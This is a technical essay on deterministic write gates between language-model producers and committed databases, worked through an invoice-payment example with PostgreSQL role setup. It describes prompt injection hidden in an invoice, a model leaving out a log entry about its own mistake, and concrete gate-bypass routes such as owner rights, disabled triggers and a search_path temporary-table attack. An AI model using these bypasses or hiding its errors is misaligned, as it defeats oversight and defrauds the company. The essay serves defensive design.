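# Deterministic admission gates for records written by language models

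## What a write gate is and what it separates

An admission gate, or write gate, is ordinary program code that stands between whatever composes a record and the database or log that stores it. The code checks each incoming record against fixed rules and existing records, and admits it only if it passes. Programmers have put checks in front of databases for decades, but they have a new reason to care about them now that companies use language models to compose records. For example, a model may read an invoice or a medical letter and fill in the row that a clerk used to type.

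In a system with a write gate, the model is the *producer*, and it submits *proposals*. A proposal doesn't count as a record until the gate admits it to the *committed store*, the tables or log that other people and programs read as fact. A clerk at a keyboard both wrote a record and committed it, but here the model only writes it, and the gate controls whether it is committed.

In an invented example, a company pays its suppliers against purchase orders. A language model reads each incoming invoice and proposes a row for the payments table with five fields: order number, supplier, amount, approver and source document. Order 17, placed with Norrland Paper, is worth 10,000. The rows already in the table for that order total 7,000, so 3,000 remains.

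### Transactions, commits, constraints and logs

Databases group changes into transactions. According to *Transactions*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, a transaction bundles several steps into a single all-or-nothing operation: other sessions cannot see the states in between, and if a failure stops the transaction, none of its steps affects the database. Suppose that paying an invoice means adding a payment row and lowering the order's remaining balance. If the power fails between the two steps, the database keeps neither change. Even a lone INSERT, the command that adds a row, automatically runs in its own transaction, according to a database course at Aalto University.

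The *commit* is the moment when a transaction's changes become permanent and visible to other sessions, according to a guide by the database-tool company Prisma. Before the commit, the database can discard the changes without a trace. Afterwards, somebody has to correct them with another transaction, and by then the payment run may have read the row and sent the money.

An *integrity constraint* is a rule that the database checks at every write, for instance that an amount must be above zero or that an order number must exist in the orders table. Neon, another database company, describes the resulting property, consistency, as data being valid and adhering to predefined rules. "Valid" here means only that the data satisfies the rules someone has written, so a constraint that requires a positive amount accepts 25,000 even if the correct amount is 2,500.

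An *audit log* records who changed what, when and on what grounds, so that someone can later reconstruct a decision and dispute it. This works only if the log is append-only, meaning that people and programs can add entries but cannot change or remove them. Most systems keep the log beside the data tables, but *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) makes it the primary record. Its prototype appends every admitted change to a log and computes the current state by replaying the log, leaving out entries that later ones have cancelled or replaced.

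### Well-formed and wrong

Developers usually ask a model for JSON, a text format for structured data, and supply a schema that lists the required fields and their types. The large providers can enforce the schema. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, and at each step of generation the model can choose only tokens (word fragments) that the grammar allows. The grammar fixes the shape of the record, but the model can still enter any value that fits. In Contextual AI's tests, accuracy sometimes fell when this mode was on.

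*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the outputs of 21 models fit a schema and whether their values were correct. GPT-5.4's answers passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of the values matched the reference exactly, and 46.9% of records were entirely correct. The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and also rejects a correct list in the wrong order. The researchers, who work for a vendor, also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. The error rate of about one value in five is therefore a poor estimate for invoice amounts. The schema pass rate was also a poor guide to which model had more accurate values. Nemotron-3-Nano passed the schema check more often than GLM-4.7 (98.7% against 96.5%) but got fewer values right (74.7% against 80.4%).

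*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, describes two errors typical of dense documents such as invoices. A model invents a value for a field that is blank on the page, or puts a plausible value in the wrong field because the page repeats dates, identifiers and amounts in one format. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) gives an example of a third kind. With a schema in force, a model wrote layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms. The same error on order 17 would turn 2,500 into 250, and no rule about the order's limit would catch it.

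A record can also match its source but be out of date. Chang and Geng illustrate this with a family's Thanksgiving plan, in which the father will land in Boston and pick up Grandma on the way home. His flight is late, so a model reschedules the afternoon. The new plan parses correctly, but it keeps the old plan's off-peak driving time, which makes the pickup impossible in rush-hour traffic. After reassigning the drivers, it also omits Grandma's pickup altogether. The same problem can occur with payments. A model that read the balance of order 17 in the morning may transcribe an invoice perfectly in the afternoon but propose a payment that no longer fits the balance, because another payment went through at noon.

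Authority is separate from accuracy. A model may fill the approver field with the finance director's name because it appears in the correspondence. The field then names a real person who has the power to approve but never did. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the same point about stored memories in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI agents that keep information between sessions. They argue that perfect recall doesn't make a memory safe if nothing limits what it can authorise and nobody can trace where it came from. Across the 435 works they coded, they found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving stored information than into governing it.

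### The gate as a function

Write $p$ for the proposal, $S$ for the stored state when the check runs and $C$ for the *constraint set*, all the admission rules taken together. The gate is then a function

$$g(p, S, C) \in \{\text{admit}, \text{reject}, \text{defer}\}.$$

A write gate is *deterministic* if the same proposal, state and rule version always give the same verdict, and *model-free* if it reaches the verdict without calling a language model or any other learned model. The two conditions are independent. For example, a classifier with frozen weights can be deterministic and still repeat errors that nobody can find by reading its code.

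Each rule in $C$ can pass, fail or be unable to finish. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking claims by financial agents, combines these results in a way that applies directly to writes. The gate rejects a record if any violation is proven, abstains if nothing fails but a required check cannot finish, and accepts only if every required check passes. It also abstains when no check applies. Without this rule, a naive implementation would accept records that nobody had written rules for, because "every check passed" is trivially true of an empty list. *FinVerify* is not model-free on the strict definition because it lets learned checkers take part, although a failure from one can only cause an abstention.

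Designers differ over what belongs under "defer". *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which governs the actions of enterprise agents, sends an otherwise allowed action to human review if its supporting evidence is removed, and denies it if secret data and an external destination are added. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) separates aborts for missing evidence from aborts for evidence that is complete but stale or mismatched. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) rejects a proposal when the state it depended on has changed, and tells the worker to resynchronise. If the deciding service is unreachable, the worker must pause and may not fall back on a local check. A workable rule that fits all three is that the gate defers when it lacks something it needs for a verdict, and rejects when it has everything it needs and the proposal fails. Deferred proposals wait in *quarantine*, a holding area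 outside the committed store.

A write gate needs only two outcomes if every rule can always finish. The write interface in *TRACE* (2026), a schema for recording agents' commitments, either stores the record if it is valid or stores nothing and returns the names of the violated constraints. Anyone may build the record by any method, since the interface checks only the submitted record.

Chang and Geng, whose rule is that a proposal is not truth, distinguish a write gate from classical input validation. They argue that validation checks the quality of commands from a submitter the system already trusts, whereas a gate decides whether a generated record may become a transaction at all. The distinction is partly convincing. A good payments system already compares each new payment with the order's balance, whoever typed it, and most rules for order 17 would look the same for a human clerk. But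 a gate also needs rules that a programmer could leave out for a clerk. Few people write a rule against citing an approval that never took place, because a clerk who did that would be committing fraud. For a model it is an ordinary error, so the gate has to look up the approval every time.

"Admission control" has a different meaning in work on the memory of AI assistants. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) compares a weighted average of five scores (utility, confidence, novelty, recency and type) for each candidate memory with a threshold, and *SAGE* (2026) uses novelty to choose between adding, merging and ignoring. Such filters keep a memory small and useful. With a weighted average, a false invoice can make up for low confidence by being new, recent and highly relevant. A write gate rejects any proposal that fails even one rule.

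### Two ancestors

The older ancestor is the *reference monitor*, which Anderson (1972) proposed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The report addressed machines shared by users with different security clearances, any of whom might be hostile and able to program. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He ruled out GCOS III, an operating system of the day, under the third requirement because nobody could have certified its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A gate containing a language model would also fail that requirement.

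Anderson's monitor uses a table of users, objects and permissions such as READ or WRITE. It can block a program's access to the payments table, but once a program has WRITE permission, the monitor can't distinguish a correct amount from an absurd one.

David Clark and David Wilson took up that problem in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error, and that bookkeeping had long had its own defences against both. Each of the four parts of their model has a counterpart in a gate for model output.

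| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data item | Data from outside, with no guarantee of integrity | The row that the model proposes |
| Constrained data item | Data that must satisfy the integrity rules | Rows in the payments table, entries in the audit log |
| Transformation procedure | A program that people have certified to take the data from one valid state to another | The gate together with the code that commits |
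| Integrity verification procedure | A program that confirms that all constrained data satisfy the rules when it runs | A nightly job that adds up the payments on every order and compares the sum with the order's value |

By induction, if a verification procedure finds the data valid today and only certified procedures change them from then on, the data remain valid. Outside data can enter only through a transformation procedure that must either turn an unconstrained item into a constrained one or reject it, whatever the item contains. This is very nearly the definition of an admission gate. The argument is weakest at certification, because a person has to judge that the procedure is right.

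Clark and Wilson also required *separation of duty*, which means that no single person can complete a transaction alone. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites this principle as the precursor of its rule that at least two independent parties must corroborate a memory before the system gives it more authority. For invoices, the principle means that the model that proposes a payment can never approve it.

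### One payment, from submission to commit

Norrland Paper sends an invoice for 2,500. The model reads it and submits a record for order 17 that lists Norrland Paper, an amount of 2,500.00, R. Osei as approver and INV-2231 as the source document. The model's process has no permission to write to the payments table.

1. The gate parses the record and finds all five fields, each of the right type, with an amount above zero.
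2. It reads order 17 from the orders table. The order is open, the supplier matches, the value is 10,000 and the committed payments come to 7,000.
3. It adds the new amount: 7,000 + 2,500 = 9,500, which is within 10,000.
4. It searches the approvals table, to which the model cannot write either, and finds that R. Osei approved INV-2231 and may approve sums of this size. The approver field in the proposal only told the gate where to look.
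5. It opens INV-2231 in the document archive and finds 2,500.00 as the total.
6. In a single transaction it inserts the payment row and appends a log entry with the proposal, the verdict and the rule version. The database commits both.

*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) separates three kinds of test for such documents: correct syntax, presence of the value in the source text, and consistent arithmetic across the fields. All three need only the record and its source document. Steps 2 to 4 depend on what the company has already ordered, paid and approved, which the invoice alone cannot establish.

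If the archive had not yet held INV-2231, the gate would have deferred the proposal until the scan arrived. The gate accepted it, so order 17 now has 9,500 committed and 500 left. If the model's process never receives the confirmation and submits the same row again, the gate computes a total of 12,000 and rejects it. The payments table stays as it was, and if the gate follows Chang and Geng's design, it logs the reason. The proposal and the rules are the same as before, so the different result comes from the change in stored state. The limit caught this duplicate only because so little of the order remained. On an order worth 20,000, the second payment would have passed the same rule and the company would have paid twice.

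## What a deterministic gate can and cannot guarantee

A duplicate payment on a 20,000 order would satisfy the limit rule and still cost the company 2,500, even though the gate had applied its rules correctly. A theorem with a short proof establishes what correct application guarantees, but that guarantee leaves a good deal out.

### The authority-separation theorem

The theorem comes from Chang and Geng. It has three assumptions:

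1. Producers can only submit proposals.
2. Nothing extends the committed store except the appending of an admitted record.
3. The gate appends a proposal only if it satisfies the constraint set $C$ in the current state of the store.

If all three hold, the correctness of the committed store relative to $C$ doesn't depend on how competent or honest the producer is, or on anything it learns.

The proof is by induction over commits, like Clark and Wilson's argument about certified procedures. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the committed records in order, and let $S_k$ be the state after $k$ of them. The claim is that every record satisfied the rules in the state it met:

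$$g(r_k, S_{k-1}, C) = \text{admit} \quad \text{for every } k \geq 1.$$

The claim holds before the first commit because there are no records yet. Suppose it holds for the first $k$ records. Producers cannot commit records directly, so the next record must have entered through the gate, which admits only records that satisfy $C$ in state $S_k$. The claim therefore holds for the first $k+1$ records.

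The argument does not depend on any property of the producer. If a model invents half its invoices, the gate rejects more of its proposals than it would from a model that invents none, but every record in the store has still passed the rules.

The induction needs a sound starting point, which for Chang and Geng is a log that is empty or holds only trusted records. A company that puts a gate in front of an existing payments table has to check the old rows first. Otherwise the gate will compute the balance of order 17 from rows that may be wrong.

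Chang and Geng concede that the theorem is simple once the gate is trusted. The hard part is making its assumptions true. They build gate closure into their system and test it, but they don't claim a machine-checked proof for the code. The gate's code also has to be correct. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) went further in *Agenra*, with a monitor that authorises an AI agent's tool calls one at a time. They wrote its core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. They still trust the Lean compiler and the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core.

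The theorem has two practical consequences. First, if an optimisation program attaches a certificate that its payment schedule is feasible, the certificate proves only that the schedule is feasible under the program's own assumptions. The gate can use it as evidence but still has to check the schedule. Second, according to Chang and Geng, the worst that a producer can do by learning from past rejections is cause too many rejections, delay repairs and choose poorly among admissible options. This holds only if learning cannot loosen $C$, for example by raising the payment limit, except through a change that itself passes admission.

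### Valid when admitted

The theorem covers only the moment of admission. In a result they call "enforcement at admission," Shivakumar and colleagues state that every committed entry passed the checks in the state at its admission, and that later observations do not change past admissions. In their running example, an agent looks up Alice's address in a directory and emails her part of a report. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor stops accepting either address for the rest of the task, but an email already sent remains an admitted call.

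The same thing can happen to order 17. Suppose the purchasing department cuts the order from 10,000 to 9,000 after the gate has admitted payments of 9,500. Every payment was within the limit when it entered, but the table now breaks the rule. The gate could have prevented this if changes to orders also had to pass its limit check.

The gate cannot detect changes to facts outside the store. For example, Norrland Paper may withdraw an invoice by telephone the day after the gate admits the payment. Nobody writes to the store when this happens, so the gate has nothing to check. A row in the payments table shows that it passed a certain version of the rules on a certain date, but not that the payment is still correct.

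### Identical evidence, different facts

Suppose Norrland Paper delivers forty boxes and bills 2,500 for them. Now suppose instead that it delivers thirty-six boxes and sends the same invoice for forty. The order, the approval and the earlier payments are the same in both cases, and the model transcribes the invoice perfectly both times. Call the honest proposal and its state $p_1$ and $S_1$, and the dishonest ones $p_2$ and $S_2$. Since $p_1 = p_2$ and $S_1 = S_2$,

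$$g(p_1, S_1, C) = g(p_2, S_2, C).$$

Because $g$ is a function, it returns the same verdict for an honest claim and a dishonest one whenever their inputs are identical. It must therefore either admit the dishonest claim or reject the honest one, unless it defers both. Deferring helps only if someone then adds information that distinguishes the two. A more sophisticated rule over the same inputs would have the same limitation.

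A random gate does no better than a deterministic one, because it admits both claims with the same probability, and so does a language model that reads the same files. More evidence would help. If the warehouse counts the boxes on arrival and enters the count in a table that the gate reads, the two states differ, and a rule can compare boxes billed with boxes received. But the gate then depends on the count being accurate, and a warehouse worker may write "forty" without counting.

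Chang and Geng claim only consistency with the observations their system has admitted, not with the physical world. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address because the directory is compromised.

In their email task, the agent may send Alice only the public fields of a confidential report, which a trusted step called Sanitize extracts. The original policy required the text to be classed as public, so the agent could also send her unrelated public text. The researchers then added a rule that the text must be the output of Sanitize. The monitor checks this against its own record of which step produced each value, so identical text from another step fails. The new rule rejected all five bad proposals captured from models and accepted all six legitimate ways of ordering the task. However, an agent could still run Sanitize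 on text from the wrong source and send the result. Blocking that required another rule restricting Sanitize's input.

### Replayable verdicts and correct ones

Because the gate is deterministic, an auditor can replay any verdict from the stored proposal, state and rule version. Shivakumar and colleagues prove a version of this for their monitor. The rules, state, request and reported tool result together determine exactly one next decision and one next state, apart from the names of new identifiers. The proof assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time, and that each check has no side effects and always returns the same answer for the same input. A rule that reads the system clock or queries an outside service violates the same-answer requirement, unless the gate stores the answer and reuses it in the replay.

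A successful replay shows only that the verdict followed from the rules, which may themselves be wrong. A gate that admits every record replays successfully, and so does a gate whose programmer typed a limit of 100,000 instead of 10,000.

A deterministic gate gives some protection against repeated submissions. Suppose a reviewer catches a particular false invoice nine times out of ten, and each judgment is independent. A producer that submits the invoice ten times then gets it through with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A deterministic gate would return the same verdict all ten times if the state hadn't changed. The producer can still alter the proposal until it finds a gap in the rules, and a gate that names the violated rule makes this search easier.

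Even a gate with faultless rules can reject a legitimate payment because of the order in which records arrive. Suppose one budget covers paper or toner, another covers paper or ink, and each has enough money for a single invoice. A paper invoice arrives first. If the gate charges it to the first budget, it must reject a later toner invoice; if it charges the second, it must reject a later ink invoice. In either case, charging the paper invoice to the other budget would have left enough money for both invoices. Shivakumar and colleagues prove the general form of this problem, which they credit to earlier work by Barth and Mitchell on digital licences. If charges are final and future requests are unknown, no deterministic method of allocation can complete every sequence that has a workable allocation.

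### Records that never arrive

The authority-separation theorem holds even for a gate that rejects every record, because the committed store is then empty and contains no errors. The theorem concerns keeping bad records out, and no gate can guarantee that good ones will appear.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a step that would violate a policy. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next. He showed that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

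- The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a *safety property*, informally a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. "No payment takes the total paid on an order above the order's value" is a safety property, because each violation is caused by a particular row that the gate can refuse.

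A gate cannot guarantee that every genuine invoice eventually gets a payment row. This is not a safety property, because a missing row could always arrive later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop acting. In the same way, if the model skips an invoice, the gate receives no proposal and runs no check. If a model keeping an audit log submitted nine true entries and left out a tenth about its own mistake, all nine would pass.

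A gate can use the same restriction as the monitor in Schneider's example and refuse further payments until a required entry has arrived. People will then notice the omission, but a single lost entry can halt the whole payment run. If the gate already has the information a required record should contain, it is better for the gate to write the record itself. For example, when it admits a payment, it has everything needed for the log entry, so it can write the entry and commit it together with the payment.

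A deadline turns some other omissions into violations the system can detect. Suppose every invoice in the document archive must have a payment row or a recorded refusal within 30 days. If neither exists by then, the rule is broken and no later record can repair it. This makes the rule a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that a monitor still can't enforce it, because it would have to stop time to prevent the violation. If the limit counted program steps instead of elapsed time, the monitor could halt the program before it reached the limit.

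*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this distinction precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the policy has not yet been violated. The fourth tick violates it, and the monitor can detect that tick but cannot prevent it.

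For invoices, a nightly job could compare the archive with the payments table and propose an "overdue" record for each unpaid invoice past its deadline. Chang and Geng specify such a mechanism, with a trusted clock and a policy for late events. In their design, a timeout only proposes a change of status, which must then pass the gate. They have not evaluated the timeout route. An overdue record shows that a payment is missing, but somebody still has to supply it. The job also depends on an independent list of what should exist, so it will never flag an invoice that was lost before it reached the archive.

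### Adding a model or a person as reviewer

Some criteria are hard to write as rules. It takes judgment to decide whether an invoice line reading "office supplies, misc." matches an order for copier paper, or whether a one-line summary of a medical letter represents the letter fairly. A gate without a reviewer has to treat all such cases alike or ignore the criterion. This is a strong reason to add a second model or a person as a reviewer, but the effect on the guarantee depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do.

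If the reviewer may only reject or defer, the gate still appends nothing that fails $C$, so the induction holds unchanged. Schneider gives the general principle that ruling out additional runs never breaks a policy a monitor can enforce, and that several monitors used together enforce all their policies. Even if the reviewer is careless or corrupt, every committed record will have satisfied the rules at admission.

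A veto can change which records the gate admits later. If the reviewer wrongly rejects the 2,500 invoice on order 17, the order still has 3,000 left, and the gate may admit a later invoice for 2,000 that would otherwise have exceeded the limit. The later invoice satisfies the rules given the records already admitted. A veto can also block a correction, which leaves the original error in force.

If the reviewer may admit a record that the gate has rejected, the proof fails at the induction step, because the next record may not satisfy $C$. The store is then only as reliable as the reviewer. This is a serious weakness when the reviewer is a model, because it reads text that the supplier wrote, and an instruction hidden in an invoice might cause it to approve the payment. A reviewer with only a veto would then let through a payment that the rules already permit, but one that can override the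 gate may let the supplier authorise its own payment.

Shivakumar and colleagues treat human approval as an extra condition, so approving the raw confidential report doesn't get it past the rule that only public text may go out. A reviewer approves one exact call, with its operation and arguments, for one use. If the agent edits the text afterwards, the approval no longer applies. Even identical text needs a new approval if the agent has recomputed it. The monitor checks that an approval exists and is unused, but not whether the reviewer judged well. When the researchers searched their model of the task for violations, they simulated a reviewer who approved every proposed email, so the other rules had to stop the bad ones. I recommend the same test for any gate that includes a reviewer.

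Businesses need exceptions, for instance when freight charges push an invoice slightly above the order's value. The rules can include such an exception by allowing a payment to exceed the order by up to 2% if the approvals table holds the controller's approval for that invoice. The gate then guarantees only that admitted records satisfy these looser rules, but anyone can read the rules to see what they allow. A rule that admits any record a reviewer signs would also be a constraint, but passing it would show only that someone signed the record.

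Running a model reviewer can take little computation. *MemLineage* (2026), a system that tracks which stored memories influenced later ones, offers an optional model judge that adds one call to a small model per write. Finding out how often the reviewer is wrong takes more work. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed memory architecture for AI systems, states that a learned validator is not a proof, and that measuring its false acceptances and rejections requires fresh evidence, including from adversarial tests. Its design records which build of the validator made each decision. This identifies the component responsible for an error but doesn't make the decision correct. Error rates measured on one build also may not apply to the next.

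*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a failed attempt to let a learned measure of meaning decide what a group of agents, some of them possibly hostile, could commit. The system compared texts by the angle between their vector representations, with a threshold of 0.65 radians. Honest agents explained themselves so differently that the 90th percentile of their distances was 0.992 radians. A filter therefore could not separate honest texts from attacks. A stricter threshold didn't help, because it sent rounds to an unfiltered fallback path, and admission rose to 100%.

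When the agents gave short extracted answers instead of explanations, the spread among honest answers fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians and attacks became easier to separate. The honest answers were then so nearly identical that ordinary string comparison would have been enough to separate the attacks. The experiment covered only one system, was run by that system's designers, and measured agreement between agents. A reviewer that compares a record with its source document has a fixed reference, so its task is probably easier. Still, the experiment is a good reason to turn free text into short fields wherever possible and to keep any proposal from skipping review when the queue is long.

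Human review takes time, and an approval is useful only if it applies to what the gate commits. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing the memory of AI agents, the gate shows the reviewer the exact bytes of an entry. The display and the decision occupy a single position in the log, so nothing can come between them, and an attacker can't swap the content after the reviewer has inspected it. The attacker can still influence how an entry looks or decide when to stop submitting, and the gate can't ensure that the reviewer reads the entry carefully.

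One sensible arrangement is to let a model reviewer hold proposals for a person, who makes the final decision but may release only those that satisfy the rules. Suppose that 1,000 proposals pass the rules and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer that catches 70% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly stops 5% of the correct ones will hold 14 wrong proposals and 49 correct ones. The person then examines 63 proposals instead of 1,000, but the other six wrong ones are still admitted. If the model could reject proposals outright, the company would lose 49 correct payments or have to resubmit them.

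The person can also ring the warehouse and ask how many boxes arrived, which a model reading the same files cannot do. The answer is new evidence that can separate the honest invoice from the dishonest one. The reviewer should enter the count in the store, not just an approval, so that the gate can compare the count with the invoice and an auditor can later see why the payment went through.

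## Removing every write path that avoids the gate

The authority-separation theorem assumes *gate closure*, meaning that nothing can reach the committed store except through the gate. Closing the gate in a relational database mostly means setting up roles and privileges. A role is an account or a group of accounts. A privilege lets a role perform one kind of operation on one object, such as inserting rows into a particular table. The commands below are for PostgreSQL, but most relational databases have equivalents.

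### Three roles and one function

For the invoice example, the administrator creates three roles. `ledger_owner` owns the payments table, the audit log and the tables that the rules read, and nobody can log in as it. The process that runs the language model logs in as `invoice_model`. A small service that triggers the database's check of waiting proposals logs in as `gate_runner`.

In PostgreSQL, roles other than its owner can't use a new table until somebody grants them privileges, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual. The administrator can therefore create everything as `ledger_owner` and grant the model's login very little. A PostgreSQL schema is a named group of tables and functions, unrelated to a JSON schema.

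```sql
CREATE ROLE ledger_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE invoice_model LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE gate_runner LOGIN;
CREATE SCHEMA intake AUTHORIZATION ledger_owner;
CREATE SCHEMA ledger AUTHORIZATION ledger_owner;
SET ROLE ledger_owner;

CREATE TABLE intake.proposals (
  id           bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  submitted_by name  NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  body         jsonb NOT NULL
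);
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA intake TO invoice_model;
GRANT INSERT (body) ON intake.proposals TO invoice_model;
```

The model's login can fill only the `body` column. PostgreSQL supplies the number and the login name, so the model can't submit a proposal under another name. The model also can't edit a proposal after submitting it.

The committed tables are in the `ledger` schema, where `invoice_model` has no privileges. The function `ledger.admit` reads one proposal and applies the rules. If the proposal passes, the function inserts the payment row and the log entry as one operation.

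```sql
BEGIN;
-- CREATE FUNCTION ledger.admit(bigint) goes here, with the rules in its body
ALTER FUNCTION ledger.admit(bigint)
  SECURITY DEFINER
  SET search_path = ledger, intake, pg_temp;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION ledger.admit(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA ledger TO gate_runner;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION ledger.admit(bigint) TO gate_runner;
COMMIT;
```

`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. `gate_runner` lacks the `INSERT` privilege on the payments table, so it can only call the function to check a proposal, and so could anyone who stole its password. If the service ran the rules and inserted the rows itself, it would need that privilege, and anyone who stole its password could insert payments without running the rules.

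Some rules still need a service. The database can't easily open INV-2231 in the document archive and read the total. A service can do this and write the total to a table that the function reads. The function then depends on the service to report the total correctly, but the service can't skip the order limit.

By default, PostgreSQL lets every role execute a new function, so the REVOKE belongs in the same transaction as the CREATE. The function also needs the `search_path` line, which lists the schemas PostgreSQL searches when code names a table without its schema. Without that line, a caller could create a temporary table called `orders` in which order 17 is worth 1,000,000. PostgreSQL searches temporary tables first unless the path puts them elsewhere, so a function that refers only to `orders` would read the false value and let a payment of 50,000 pass the limit check.

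CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends putting `pg_temp` last in the search path, revoking EXECUTE from PUBLIC, and not letting untrusted users create objects in any schema. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Security*, the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects. Databases created in version 14 or earlier need checking because they may still let every role create objects in the default schema, `public`.

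### What can undo the arrangement

A table's owner, including any member of the owning role, can always alter or drop the table. An owner can therefore remove a constraint, insert a row that the constraint would reject, and put the constraint back. It is easy to give a model these rights over the payments table by mistake, because many web frameworks create their tables with the same login that the application, and any model running inside it, later uses.

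PostgreSQL skips permission checks for superusers, and some built-in roles are nearly as powerful but easier to overlook. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, members of `pg_write_all_data` can insert, update and delete rows in every table, but the role doesn't bypass row-level security, which filters the rows a role may read or change. An administrator can therefore block these writes to the payments table by turning on row-level security with a policy that allows only reading. The gate function can still write because it runs as the table's owner, which PostgreSQL exempts by default. Row-level security can't contain two other roles, which let members write files or run programs on the server. Crunchy Data's *Predefined Roles* notes that these roles bypass the database's own checks and could give a member superuser-level access.

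Some teams put the admission rules in triggers, which are functions that run automatically when a row changes. A table's owner can switch ordinary triggers off. PostgreSQL also uses internal triggers to check foreign keys, such as the rule that a payment's order must exist, and its manual says that only superusers can disable those. Devienne (2025) asked whether the manual was wrong in the mailing-list thread *DISABLE TRIGGER doc wrong?*, and another participant, Pavel Luzanov, tested version 17.5 and found that it was right. The restriction protects little, since the owner can drop the foreign key.

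Setting `session_replication_role` to `replica` also stops ordinary triggers and foreign-key checks from running in the current session. Normally only a superuser can change this setting, but an administrator can give another role the SET privilege, which Crunchy Data describes as meaningful only for such restricted settings. The same mechanism affects logical replication, in which one database sends its row changes to another. Katz and Smith explain in *Doc*, a correction to the manual, that triggers don't fire by default on the receiving side. A trigger set to `ENABLE ALWAYS` fires in both cases.

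Bulk loading with the COPY command requires the INSERT privilege and fires triggers, so it does not bypass the gate by itself. Import jobs are dangerous when they run as the owner or a superuser. A full restore also loads the rows before it creates the triggers, so no trigger checks them.

Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, and they usually run with the owner's rights. An AI coding agent that writes migrations can therefore write to the payments table unless somebody reviews its scripts. A migration can also weaken the gate by accident. `CREATE OR REPLACE FUNCTION` keeps the function's permissions but resets its other properties, so a new version that repeats `SECURITY DEFINER` but leaves out `search_path` makes the false-orders attack possible again. Dropping and recreating the function lets everyone execute it again.

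| Way round the gate | Configuration check |
|---|---|
| Table owner | `pg_tables` shows an owner that cannot log in, and no producer is a member of that role |
| Superuser or powerful built-in role | `rolsuper` in `pg_roles` is false for every producer, and `pg_auth_members` shows no producer in the three built-in roles above |
| Disabled triggers | `tgenabled` in `pg_trigger` is `A` (always) for each admission trigger; `D` means off |
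| Session setting | `has_parameter_privilege` returns false for each producer on `session_replication_role` |
| Bulk loads and replication | Import jobs write to `intake.proposals`, and `pg_subscription` lists no feed into a committed table |
| Migrations | The migration login is separate, no producer can read its password, and a person reviews each script |
| Unsafe function settings | For each function with `prosecdef` true in `pg_proc`, `proconfig` sets the path and `proacl` gives PUBLIC no access; an empty `proacl` means that everyone can call it |
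| Shared credentials | `pg_stat_activity` shows each login connecting only from its own machine |
| Backups | The storage provider's permission list gives producers no right to replace or delete backups, and one copy sits in a separate account |

All of these checks assume that PostgreSQL enforces its privileges correctly. On 12 November 2026 its developers fixed 52 vulnerabilities, 32 of them rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026). Some allowed code execution through text-search functions, which a login with very few privileges can normally call. Another allowed SQL injection through a constraint's name in `pg_dump`, the backup program, so administrators have to update the backup tools as well as the server. Version 14 will get no more fixes.

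### Sending payments after the commit

The database can roll back a row but not a bank transfer. If the gate calls the bank during its transaction and the transaction then fails, Norrland Paper has its 2,500 but the payments table has no row for it, so the gate would admit the same invoice again. If the program commits first and then calls the bank, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment row and no transfer.

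An *outbox* table solves both problems. The function inserts an outbox row with the payee, the amount and the payment's number in the same transaction as the payment row, so the database keeps both rows or neither. After the commit, a separate program called the sender reads the outbox row, calls the bank and marks the row as sent.

If the sender crashes after the bank has acted but before marking the row, it will call the bank again when it restarts. Each request should carry the payment's number as an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Banks may keep these keys only for a limited time. An old backup will lack recent payments or show them as unsent, so after restoring one, somebody should compare the tables with the bank statement before restarting the gate and the sender.

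Only the sender should hold the bank credentials. If the model's process could read them, it could pay a supplier without submitting a proposal. In the database, the sender needs permission only to read the outbox and update the "sent" column, so it can't alter an amount there.

### The PocketOS deletion

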